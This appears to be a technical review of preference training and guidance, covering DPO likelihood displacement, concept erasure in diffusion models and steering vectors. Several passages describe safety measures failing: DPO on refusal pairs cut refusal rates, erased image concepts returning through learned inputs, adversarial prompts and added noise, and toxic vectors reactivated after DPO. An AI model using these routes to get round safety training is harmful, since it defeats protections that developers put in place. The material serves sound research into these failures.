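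For harmlessness, the only difference between the two prompts can be whether a note in brackets asks for a harmless or a harmful response. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the wording as similar as possible, even if this weakens the contrast, so that the answers don't differ in unrelated ways. They wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, and used about 40,000 conversations for each attribute. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with a preference model and reinforcement learning. They left DPO to future work, although it could use the same pairs of answers.

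When the 7-billion-parameter model also wrote the training pairs, GPT-4 judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained with ordinary AI feedback in 85% of comparisons. This fell to 60% when a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the pairs, and GPT-4 slightly preferred ordinary AI feedback on helpfulness. A larger model is better at judging answers, so there is less to gain from labeling them by the prompts that produced them.

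Yang and colleagues also compared the method with supervised fine-tuning on the answers to the wanted prompt alone. Human raters scored the two methods almost equally on harmlessness when the smaller model wrote the data, but strongly preferred the contrastive method on helpfulness. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the unwanted answers, because only the contrastive method uses reinforcement learning.

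The labels were also far from perfect. On harmlessness, the preference model matched human choices only 52% of the time when the smaller model wrote the pairs and 56% when the larger one did. On helpfulness, the rates were 64% and 67%, respectively.

### Learning from two weak answers

Like contrastive decoding, preference training can contrast a stronger model with a weaker one, by taking chosen answers from the stronger model and rejected answers from the weaker one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that this can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model being trained already writes.

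Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on chosen answers from weaker models lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen answers, paired with even worse ones, raised it to 64.5.

In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues showed how the contrast between chosen and rejected answers steers a model. They took Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and trained it on answers with only two or three.

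| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised, 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised training made the model's answers more like the examples. With DPO, the model learned to use more headings from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Because nothing in the pairs indicated how many headings were enough, it used far more than either answer had, until nearly every word was a heading.

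They then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had collected answers from many strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no ratings. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. OLMo 2 7B, another open model, scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with the original data.

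A simplified case explains why two poor teachers can help a better student. Let each teacher be a classifier that labels an input 1 or 0 according to which side of a boundary it falls on. Write $\hat\theta_c$ and $\hat\theta_r$ for the unit vectors at right angles to the two teachers' boundaries. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's label $y_c$ over the second's label $y_r$ moves it by $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. Inputs on which the teachers agree contribute nothing. Averaged over normally distributed inputs, the movement is

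$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(\hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r)$$

If the better teacher has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the correct direction and the worse one 0.1, their difference still has a positive component of 0.2 in that direction. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Geng and colleagues prove that in high dimensions these errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's own, so a limited amount of training improves the student. With too much training, the student also learns the teachers' errors.

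Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired answers grew, up to about half a point on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. But pairing the 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of the 32-billion or 14-billion model made Tülu worse than before training. In both cases, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fell together. Geng and colleagues suggest that because both answers were much better than Tülu's own, training taught it to avoid good behaviour.

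### A loss that depends only on the gap

The chosen answer can become less likely during training because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probability changes. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.37 and the rejected one 0.30, and after training the probabilities are 0.22 and 0.02. With β at 0.1, the loss has improved from 0.69 to 0.59 because the rejected answer fell by a much larger factor. Together, the two answers have lost 0.43 of probability, which has gone to answers outside the pair. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had stayed at 0.37 and the rejected one had fallen to about 0.034.

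The KL penalty in the derivation might seem to rule this out, since it covers every possible answer. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show why it doesn't. Write $t$ for an answer's new probability divided by its reference probability. Each answer then contributes

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\;t\log t$$

to the penalty. The function $t\log t$ is zero at $t=1$ and lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. Lowering an answer to 37% of its reference probability therefore reduces its own share of the penalty. The full penalty still can't fall below zero, because other answers have to rise and their shares grow.

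Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that applies the penalty only to answers in the training data. Every optimal solution to that objective lowers both the chosen and the rejected answer to at most 37% of their reference probabilities, as long as some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. Because the loss is consistent with both this objective and the RLHF objective, minimizing it doesn't favor the RLHF solution.

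### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of chosen answers while the training loss improves. Earlier researchers attributed this to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt per run, with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

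| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |

The drop in Llama's probability of "Yes" is harmless because the probability moved to the same word in lowercase or with a leading space. OLMo's result, however, is the opposite of what the training data meant.

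In its last step, a language model compares a vector for the current position, called the hidden embedding, with a fixed vector for each token, called the token's unembedding. The dot product of the two is the token's logit. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between those two tokens' unembeddings.

Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how negative the token is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the chosen vector minus the rejected one is −1, so training makes the hidden embedding less negative. A step of size 2 changes the logit of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +2. If the probabilities were 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", they become 0.24, less than 0.01 and 0.76. The step lowers the loss by widening the gap in logits between "No"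 and "Never", but it also makes "Yes" the most likely token.

Real token vectors have thousands of numbers, and training changes the token vectors too. Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-token answers. The chosen token tends to lose more probability when its vector is more similar to the rejected token's. The tokens whose vectors align best with the chosen vector minus the rejected vector gain the most probability. Two words with similar meanings share most of their vectors, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part, and the difference may point toward something unrelated or opposite to both.

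Longer answers also involve the hidden embeddings at every position. Let $H_+$ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen answer and $H_-$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$H_+\cdot H_- - \lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

A high score predicts a large fall in the chosen answer's probability. Razin and colleagues took subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, at five score levels and trained a model on each. The chosen answers' probability fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in those with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, didn't predict the falls.

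The score depends on length as well as meaning. If the summed embeddings point in the same direction, with length 8 for the chosen answer and 10 for the rejected one, the score is 80 − 64 = 16. Swapping the answers gives 80 − 100 = −20. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data with a version of the score that corrects for length.

### Training to refuse

The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so another model picked the better one.

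After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models showed similar drops on new requests. The training had no other goal that could have competed with refusing.

When both answers in a pair are refusals, the pair is like one that prefers "No" to "Never". Both answers decline the request, so training on the difference between them does little to reinforce refusal. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers both had high CHES scores, and training on either type alone reduced refusals.

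### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain displacement by the way a model turns logits into probabilities. Consider a training step that only pushes down a rejected token $l$. With step size $\eta$, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad\text{for every other token } i$$

Tokens that are already likely gain the most. The table shows a step of size 2, first with the unlikely token D rejected and then with the likely token A rejected.

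| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.01 |

Pushing down D frees only 0.01 of probability, yet A gains 0.17, almost all of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If B were the chosen answer, it would lose more than half its probability. Pushing down A instead of D spreads A's lost probability over the other tokens, including B.

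For simple classifiers, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected option always loses probability and the most likely other option always gains it. Among the remaining options, likely ones usually gain probability and unlikely ones usually lose it. This effect is stronger when the rejected option was unlikely to begin with.

They tested this on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, nearly every answer they tracked became less likely, including the chosen answers and rephrasings of them. To find where the probability had gone, they went through the chosen answer word by word and recorded the probability of the model's top word at each position. The total log-probability of these top words rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. A model that puts this much probability on its top words is more likely to repeat itself.

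Explaining why "Yes" replaced "No" in OLMo requires the shared vectors in Razin and colleagues' account, because the squeezing effect alone can't cause this reversal in a one-token answer. The push toward the chosen token and the push away from the rejected one start from the same probabilities. If training could set each logit separately, the $p_i$ terms would cancel and only the chosen and rejected logits would change, so the chosen token would have to become more likely. In longer answers, the model predicts each token after the first differing word from different preceding text, so the terms no longer cancel and squeezing can occur.

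The two accounts also differ on which pairs do the most harm. Ren and Sutherland expect it to be pairs with a rejected answer that the model would rarely write, while Razin and colleagues expect it to be pairs whose two answers have similar embeddings. In the refusal experiment, the models wrote both answers, which should have limited squeezing, but refusals still collapsed. This suggests that similarity was the main cause there. Squeezing is a more plausible cause when other models wrote the answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in vision-language models, where the effect comes from rejected answers that the model can already rule out easily.

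### When displacement is harmless

Some displacement is almost unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO must lower the probability of chosen answers. If these answers are typical of what the reference model writes, their average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\bigr) \le 0$$

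Any change to the model, even a good one, then makes its old answers less likely on average. But chosen answers are a selected group and may come from another model, so the argument doesn't apply to every dataset. Razin and colleagues' pairs with low CHES scores are a counterexample.

The effect of displacement depends on which answers gain probability. An open question, such as a request for advice, has many good answers, so losing one particular wording does little harm. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless there. Displacement is riskier in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on maths and reasoning.

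Researchers also use the word "displacement" loosely. *ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in a vision-language model in which DPO left the chosen answers with a reward of about +2 and the rejected ones with −25. This reward is β times the change in log-probability from the reference model, so the chosen answers were still more likely than before training. They had only lost part of an earlier gain, which doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement.

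Pushing a model away from rejected answers may also have benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two parts of the DPO loss and finds that this push had no clear effect on the answers the model was learning, but later in training it affected the model's behaviour on unfamiliar data. This may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

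### Remedies

The most direct remedy for displacement is to leave out the pairs that cause it. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The filter therefore discards most of the data, and requires the model's internal embeddings. Training on human-labelled refusals and harmful answers from a varied set of other models also avoided displacement.

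Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, but after four passes of DPO its answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same reason for the success of DPO on answers that the model has just written itself.

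Other methods change the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's term by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. Write $a$ and $b$ for the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers. The margin becomes

$$\beta\,(a - f\,b)$$

If both log-probabilities fall by the same amount $d$, the ordinary margin stays the same, but this margin shrinks by $\beta(1-f)\,d$, so the loss now discourages a joint fall. With $f$ above 1, the loss would reward a joint fall, and Llama 3 8B trained with $f = 1.05$ soon produced unreadable text.

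A lower $f$ keeps the chosen answers more probable but weakens the model's ability to tell them from rejected ones. With $f$ at 0.95, the chosen answers in the test set had a perplexity of 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO, which means the model gave them a much higher probability. The effect on quality was small. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, plain DPO raised Llama 3 8B from 5.64 to 6.51 despite displacement, and the best version of DPO-Shift reached 6.74. Only 7 of 16 settings beat plain DPO on Llama, and 3 of 16 on Qwen 2 7B, so a developer who chose a setting without testing it could easily get a worse model than plain DPO would produce.

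Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO changes the penalty itself, replacing $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$. This function is lowest at $t=1$, so an answer adds least to the penalty when its probability hasn't changed. The method works like DPO with a β that increases for answers that become less likely. They report competitive quality and less displacement than with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

A simpler and more common fix adds a supervised term that rewards the model for keeping chosen answers likely. In Razin and colleagues' refusal test, this prevented the collapse, although filtering raised refusals more. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) studied how such a loss affects other abilities by training Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings. In most pairs, the chosen answer was a long analysis and the rejected answer was a shortened version without the figures. In the rest, the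 chosen answer selected the correct software tool and the rejected answer selected a wrong one.

The supervised term kept the chosen answers about as likely as before. More than 96% of the growth in the margin came from making rejected answers less likely. Yuan then tested three tasks with strict output formats, each with 160 questions, over eight training runs.

| Task | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
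| Extracting three facts from a filing | −0.6 points |
| Writing a tool request | −3.5 points |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | −30 points |

The preference pairs included only the tool requests. The sorting task did worst in all eight runs. It requires a bare label, the format least like the long answers that training favoured. Part of the loss came from outputs that weren't valid labels. Monitoring the probability of chosen answers would not have revealed this loss.

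Yuan ran no comparison without the supervised term, so the experiment can't show how much worse plain DPO would have been, or whether the push away from rejected answers caused the damage. The long chosen answers alone could have taught the model the wrong format. The training also changed only 0.034% of the model's weights, on pairs whose chosen and rejected answers were easy to tell apart. Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li of 20 variants of DPO, none of which reliably beat the original.

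## Where the methods are mathematically the same

Guidance applies a contrast during sampling, while DPO trains one into the model's weights. Under certain conditions the two give the same result, so a developer can use either.

### Guidance as a training objective

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, wanted to avoid guidance because it doubles the cost of sampling. They worked with autoregressive image models, which produce a picture token by token, as a language model produces text. For an image $x$ with label $c$, guidance at strength $s$ aims at

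$$p(x\mid c)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{s}$$

The ratio measures how much more common the image is under its label than among all images. Condition Contrastive Alignment (CCA) learns it by training a score $r$ to separate real image-label pairs from pairs with shuffled labels. Real pairs occur in proportion to $p(x\mid c)$ and shuffled ones in proportion to $p(x)$, so the best score is the log of the ratio. CCA then borrows a step from DPO and defines the score through the model itself:

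$$r(x,c) = \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x\mid c)}$$

When $r$ reaches its best value, the new model's distribution is the old model's distribution multiplied by the ratio to the power $s$, which is the distribution guidance is meant to sample from. Training took about 1% as long as pretraining, and it made pictures generated without guidance about as good as guided ones.

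DPO can reach the same distribution. *MCLR* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses an image of the right class as the chosen answer and an image of a random class as the rejected one. The log-odds that the first of two such images is the chosen one equal the difference between their values of $\log p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, so DPO learns this log-ratio as its reward. Its optimum is therefore the same as CCA's with $s = 1/\beta$.

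Li and colleagues' own objective is slightly different:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\bigr] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(x\mid c) - \log p_\theta(y\mid c)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ comes from class $c$ and $y$ from a random class. The first term is ordinary training, and the second raises images of the right class relative to the others, with strength $\eta$. Collecting the terms for each image shows that the optimum is proportional to

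$$p(x\mid c) + \eta\,\bigl(p(x\mid c) - p(x)\bigr)$$

wherever this is positive. Elsewhere the objective would keep improving as the probability approached zero, so Li and colleagues set a minimum probability, which can be tiny.

CCA and conditional DPO multiply by a ratio, while MCLR adds a difference. For a hypothetical class with three kinds of picture, the table shows how often each kind occurs in the class and among all images, followed by each method's optimum.

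| Picture | In the class | Among all images | Ratio, strength 1 | Difference, strength 1 | Ratio, strength 3 | Difference, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the class | 50% | 20% | 76% | 80% | 44% | 97% |
| Similar to other classes | 49% | 79.9% | 18% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Rare but distinctive | 1% | 0.1% | 6% | 2% | 56% | 3% |

At strength 3, the ratio gives most of the probability to a picture that makes up only 1% of the class, for the same reason that division favoured grey static over portraits. The difference gives that picture at most 3% at any strength, but it eliminates the second kind of picture, which makes up almost half of the real class.

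### The weighting behind the proof

Neither optimum describes guidance in diffusion models exactly. Bradley and Nakkiran showed that guided samplers don't produce the ratio distribution. Li and colleagues therefore compare scores at each noise level instead of comparing finished images.

In their diffusion version, the model learns to remove noise well from images of the right class and, with a minus sign in the loss, badly from other images. The proof needs one change to this loss. Each noisy image $y$ from a random class must receive the weight

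$$\frac{p_t(y\mid c)}{p_t(y)}$$

so that images that could pass for class $c$ count more. Write $s_c$ and $s_u$ for the scores with and without the label. At a given noisy image, examples from the class turn up with density $p_t(x\mid c)$ and random examples with density $p_t(x)$. The weight turns the second density into the first. Apart from this common factor and a constant, the loss for a predicted score $s$ becomes

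$$(1+\eta)\,\lVert s - s_c\rVert^2 - \eta\,\lVert s - s_u\rVert^2$$

The two parts together contain $(1+\eta)-\eta = 1$ copy of $\lVert s\rVert^2$, so there is a single minimum, at

$$s = (1+\eta)\,s_c - \eta\,s_u$$

This is the guidance formula with $w = \eta$.

Without the weight, the best score still has the form $s_c + a\,(s_c - s_u)$ wherever MCLR's difference formula is positive, but the strength depends on the image. With $R$ for the ratio $p_t(x\mid c)/p_t(x)$,

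$$a = \frac{1}{(1+1/\eta)\,R - 1}$$

At $\eta = 1$, the strength depends on the ratio of how common an image is in the class to how common it is overall. The strength is about 0.05 at a ratio of 10, 1 at a ratio of 1, and 5 at a ratio of 0.6. It grows without limit as the ratio falls to 0.5, and below 0.5 the loss has no minimum unless the researchers cap the size of the score. Dynamic Negative Guidance has a similar problem when the unwanted concept is almost certainly present.

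Li and colleagues trained the unweighted version, so their experiments don't test the exact equivalence. The proof works for almost any two distributions. It gives the negative-prompt formula for a wanted and an unwanted prompt, and the Autoguidance method for a strong and a weak model. This generality makes the proof convenient for translating between methods, but it can't explain why guidance improves pictures.

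Their account of leakage between classes offers a possible reason. Suppose a model's images for a label are a mixture of the right class and all classes:

$$p_{\text{model}}(x\mid c) = (1-\eta)\,p(x\mid c) + \eta\,p(x)$$

Adding $\eta\,(p(x\mid c)-p(x))$ removes the leak and leaves exactly $p(x\mid c)$. In a simulation with four clusters and a 75% leak, MCLR came closest to the true clusters at a strength of 0.75, and stronger contrast could distort the generated clusters. Li and colleagues expect real models to make more complicated errors.

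The next table compares the methods on two diffusion models, EDM2-S and EDM2-L, and one autoregressive model, VAR. The numbers measure distance from real images, so lower is better. For each method, Li and colleagues report the checkpoint or guidance strength that scored lowest.

| Method | EDM2-S | EDM2-L | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 95.2 | 67.7 | 182.1 |
| Guidance | 43.8 | 39.9 | 45.1 |
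| CCA | 62.4 | 51.5 | 46.8 |
| Conditional DPO | 61.0 | 51.9 | 46.6 |
| MCLR | 52.7 | 42.5 | 44.3 |

CCA and conditional DPO score almost the same on every model, as expected from their shared optimum. On the diffusion models, both score much worse than guidance, and MCLR comes closer to it. MCLR also makes the images less varied. On EDM2-S, it lowers recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a model covers, from 0.61 to 0.51, while guidance lowers it to 0.57.

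### Preference models as guidance

The replacement also works the other way, with preference training supplying the contrast for guidance. In Preference-Guided Diffusion (PGD), Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, train an image model with DPO and then use both it and the original at every sampling step:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

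At $w = 1$ the formula gives the DPO model. DPO's exact optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If training reached that optimum, applying the formula to log-probabilities would multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{wr/\beta}$, which is the optimum of DPO with $\beta$ divided by $w$. A developer could then train lightly and strengthen the preference afterwards by raising $w$. Bradley and Nakkiran's result means that this equivalence is only approximate for diffusion models.

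In a second version, contrastive PGD, Jiang and colleagues train one copy of the model on preferred images and another on dispreferred images, both with the ordinary diffusion loss instead of the DPO loss. The sampler adds $w$ times the difference between the two copies' predictions to the original model's prediction. This is the general formula for a contrast, with a separate model for each of its three terms.

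Jiang and colleagues argue that this training is equivalent to DPO with a different weight on each pair. Their derivation leaves out part of the DPO gradient. Write $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ for the two copies, and $x_w$ and $x_l$ for the preferred and dispreferred images. If the combined model has log-probability $\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log\pi_+ - \log\pi_-$, up to a constant, DPO moves the copies in the directions

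$$\nabla\log\pi_+(x_w) - \nabla\log\pi_+(x_l) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla\log\pi_-(x_l) - \nabla\log\pi_-(x_w)$$

Contrastive PGD keeps only the first term of each copy's loss. It drops the terms that would push each copy away from the other's images, so no rejected example enters either loss with a minus sign. Subtraction happens only during sampling, when a user can change its strength or turn it off.

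Six automatic scorers compared the resulting images with those of the unmodified models on two sets of prompts. The average win rate on SDXL was 65% for DPO, 70% for PGD and 71% for contrastive PGD, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it was 64%, 64% and 69%. Scores improved up to a strength of about 6 and then declined, with a smaller decline for copies with less training. The contrast also transferred to models that other researchers had already tuned, raising the win rate of one of them, SPO-SDXL, from 77% to 82%.

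Running extra models slows sampling, but Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to imitate the combined predictions. An earlier method, Diffusion-NPO, trains its negative model with DPO on pairs with swapped labels. *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple* also describes the overhead of maintaining two models as a drawback.

### Negative guidance written into the weights

A user who has a model's files can turn off a negative prompt. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method meant to make the prompt's effect permanent. ESD needs only the name of the concept and the model.

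During training, the model draws partly finished pictures from a prompt such as "Van Gogh". A frozen copy of the original predicts the noise in each picture with and without the prompt, and the model learns to match

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

After 1,000 steps, the name of the concept works as its own negative prompt. Ordinary guidance then amplifies the reversal. If training leaves the unprompted prediction unchanged, sampling at guidance scale γ gives

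$$\epsilon_\varnothing + \gamma\,(\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_\varnothing) = \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma\eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

At the common scale of 7.5, a model trained with $\eta = 1$ moves away from the concept with strength 7.5.

Gandikota and colleagues derive the training target from $p(x)/p(c\mid x)^{\eta}$, the division formula for negative prompts. The target covers only the model's response to one prompt, while the formula covers everything the model might generate. How far the change spreads to other prompts depends on which weights they train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the model, and suits artists' names. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and suits content such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

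On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, ESD-u cut the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of its training data, produced 417. Stronger training removed more nudity but did more damage to unrelated pictures:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
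| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

*Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when it applies negative guidance to the training of autoregressive image models.

Whole objects were harder to erase cleanly. Across ten classes, the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78% to 13%, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78% to 63%. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but reduced accuracy on the other classes to 49%. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised 54% of the churches.

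### Neighbouring concepts

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD and five other methods with 5,056 prompts that combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". After ESD, the erased concepts still appeared in about 33% of the pictures whose prompts included them, down from 93%. Concepts that should have survived appeared in only 54%, down from 92%, and the drop was largest for those closest in meaning to the erased concept.

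Erasure often missed versions of the target concept and also damaged related concepts. For example, the model could still generate a red car after "car" was erased, and erasing "red car" damaged images of red buses. When Saha and colleagues erased broad categories such as "vehicle", members of the erased category still appeared in more than 80% of cases across six categories. Attributes also moved to the wrong object. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

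ESD specifies what to move away from but not what to draw instead. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that an empty prompt or a fixed generic concept makes a poor replacement. Choosing a replacement for each erased concept, based on how the change affects other concepts, preserved unrelated concepts better.

### Whether the concept was gone

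A model that no longer produces Van Gogh's style when asked might have lost the ability, or might still have it but not use it. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried to recover ten objects and three art styles after they had been erased. The table compares ESD with gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely. The first five rows show how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and the last row shows accuracy on unrelated concepts.

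| Test | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Learned input | 66% | 32% | 1% |
| Adversarial prompt | 21% | 17% | 7% |
| Original model draws the first 10 of 50 steps | 55% | 37% | 3% |
| Extra noise during sampling | 31% | 28% | 3% |
| Unrelated concepts | 71% | 70% | 52% |

The second test, textual inversion, searches for an artificial word that makes the model draw the concept. Both this search and the original model's unfinished pictures could supply some of the missing information. The extra noise contains nothing about the concept, but adding it still brought the concept back in more than a quarter of cases. However, Lu and colleagues ran the noise test several times and kept the image most similar to the concept.

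They conclude that ESD mainly steers the model away from a concept that it can still draw. Gradient ascent removed the concepts more thoroughly but did much more damage elsewhere. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) describes erasure as fragile even under unrelated training, based on a test that taught erased models to draw a particular dog from four pictures. These results contradict the claim by Gandikota and colleagues that users could not get around ESD even with access to the weights.

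### DPO as a steering vector

A third equivalence would connect DPO to activation steering. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, start from the same dot product as Razin and colleagues, between the final hidden state $h$ and a token's vector $e$. For a chosen token $y_w$ and a rejected token $y_l$, the part of the calculation that turns logits into probabilities cancels, which leaves

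$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x) = h\cdot(e_{y_w} - e_{y_l})$$

Training moves $h$ along the difference between the two token vectors, as in the example of "No" and "Never". To that extent, DPO trains the model to shift $h$ by a steering vector.

Raina and colleagues then claim that DPO as a whole acts like one steering vector. They measured how DPO shifted the final hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each new prompt. The cosine similarity between the individual shifts and their average was mostly above 0.9. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's hidden states made the model behave much as it did before DPO.

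These measurements don't test the derivation, because the average shift is not a difference between token vectors. Subtracting the average shift also adds little independent evidence, because if every shift is close to the average, the subtraction nearly restores the original hidden states, which determine the next token. The results suggest that this training shifted the final layer's hidden states in much the same way on most prompts. That could reflect a common change in tone or format. The results provide little evidence about changes in earlier layers.

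Jafari and colleagues point out that the identity applies to one pair of tokens after one shared prompt. Different pairs give different directions. Suppose the right answer to one question is "Yes" and to another is "No". Training on both should make the model more accurate, but the two token differences are exact opposites, so they average to zero. A shared direction for accuracy would have to come from somewhere else in the model. For longer answers, the identity is exact only at the first token where the answers differ. Raina and colleagues need a further approximation to get from these separate directions to a common one.

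Jafari and colleagues' own method also uses the DPO loss, but it changes the attention layers, so its effect can vary with the prompt. They compared its average shift for each concept with a steering vector built from paired examples. The two were more similar for some concepts than for others, so preference training doesn't necessarily produce the same direction as ordinary steering.

### Toxic vectors that survive DPO

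*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines what DPO changes inside GPT-2 medium. Some of the model's layers add fixed vectors to the activations, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Lee and colleagues found that some of these vectors promote insults and swear words. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, and it needed about 6,700 pairs.

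After DPO training, the average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed. For every parameter, the cosine similarity between its values before and after DPO was above 0.99. Many small changes instead shifted the activations out of the regions that trigger those vectors. In Llama 2 7B, DPO turned the vectors off through the gates that control how much of each one gets through. Lee and colleagues could make the models toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

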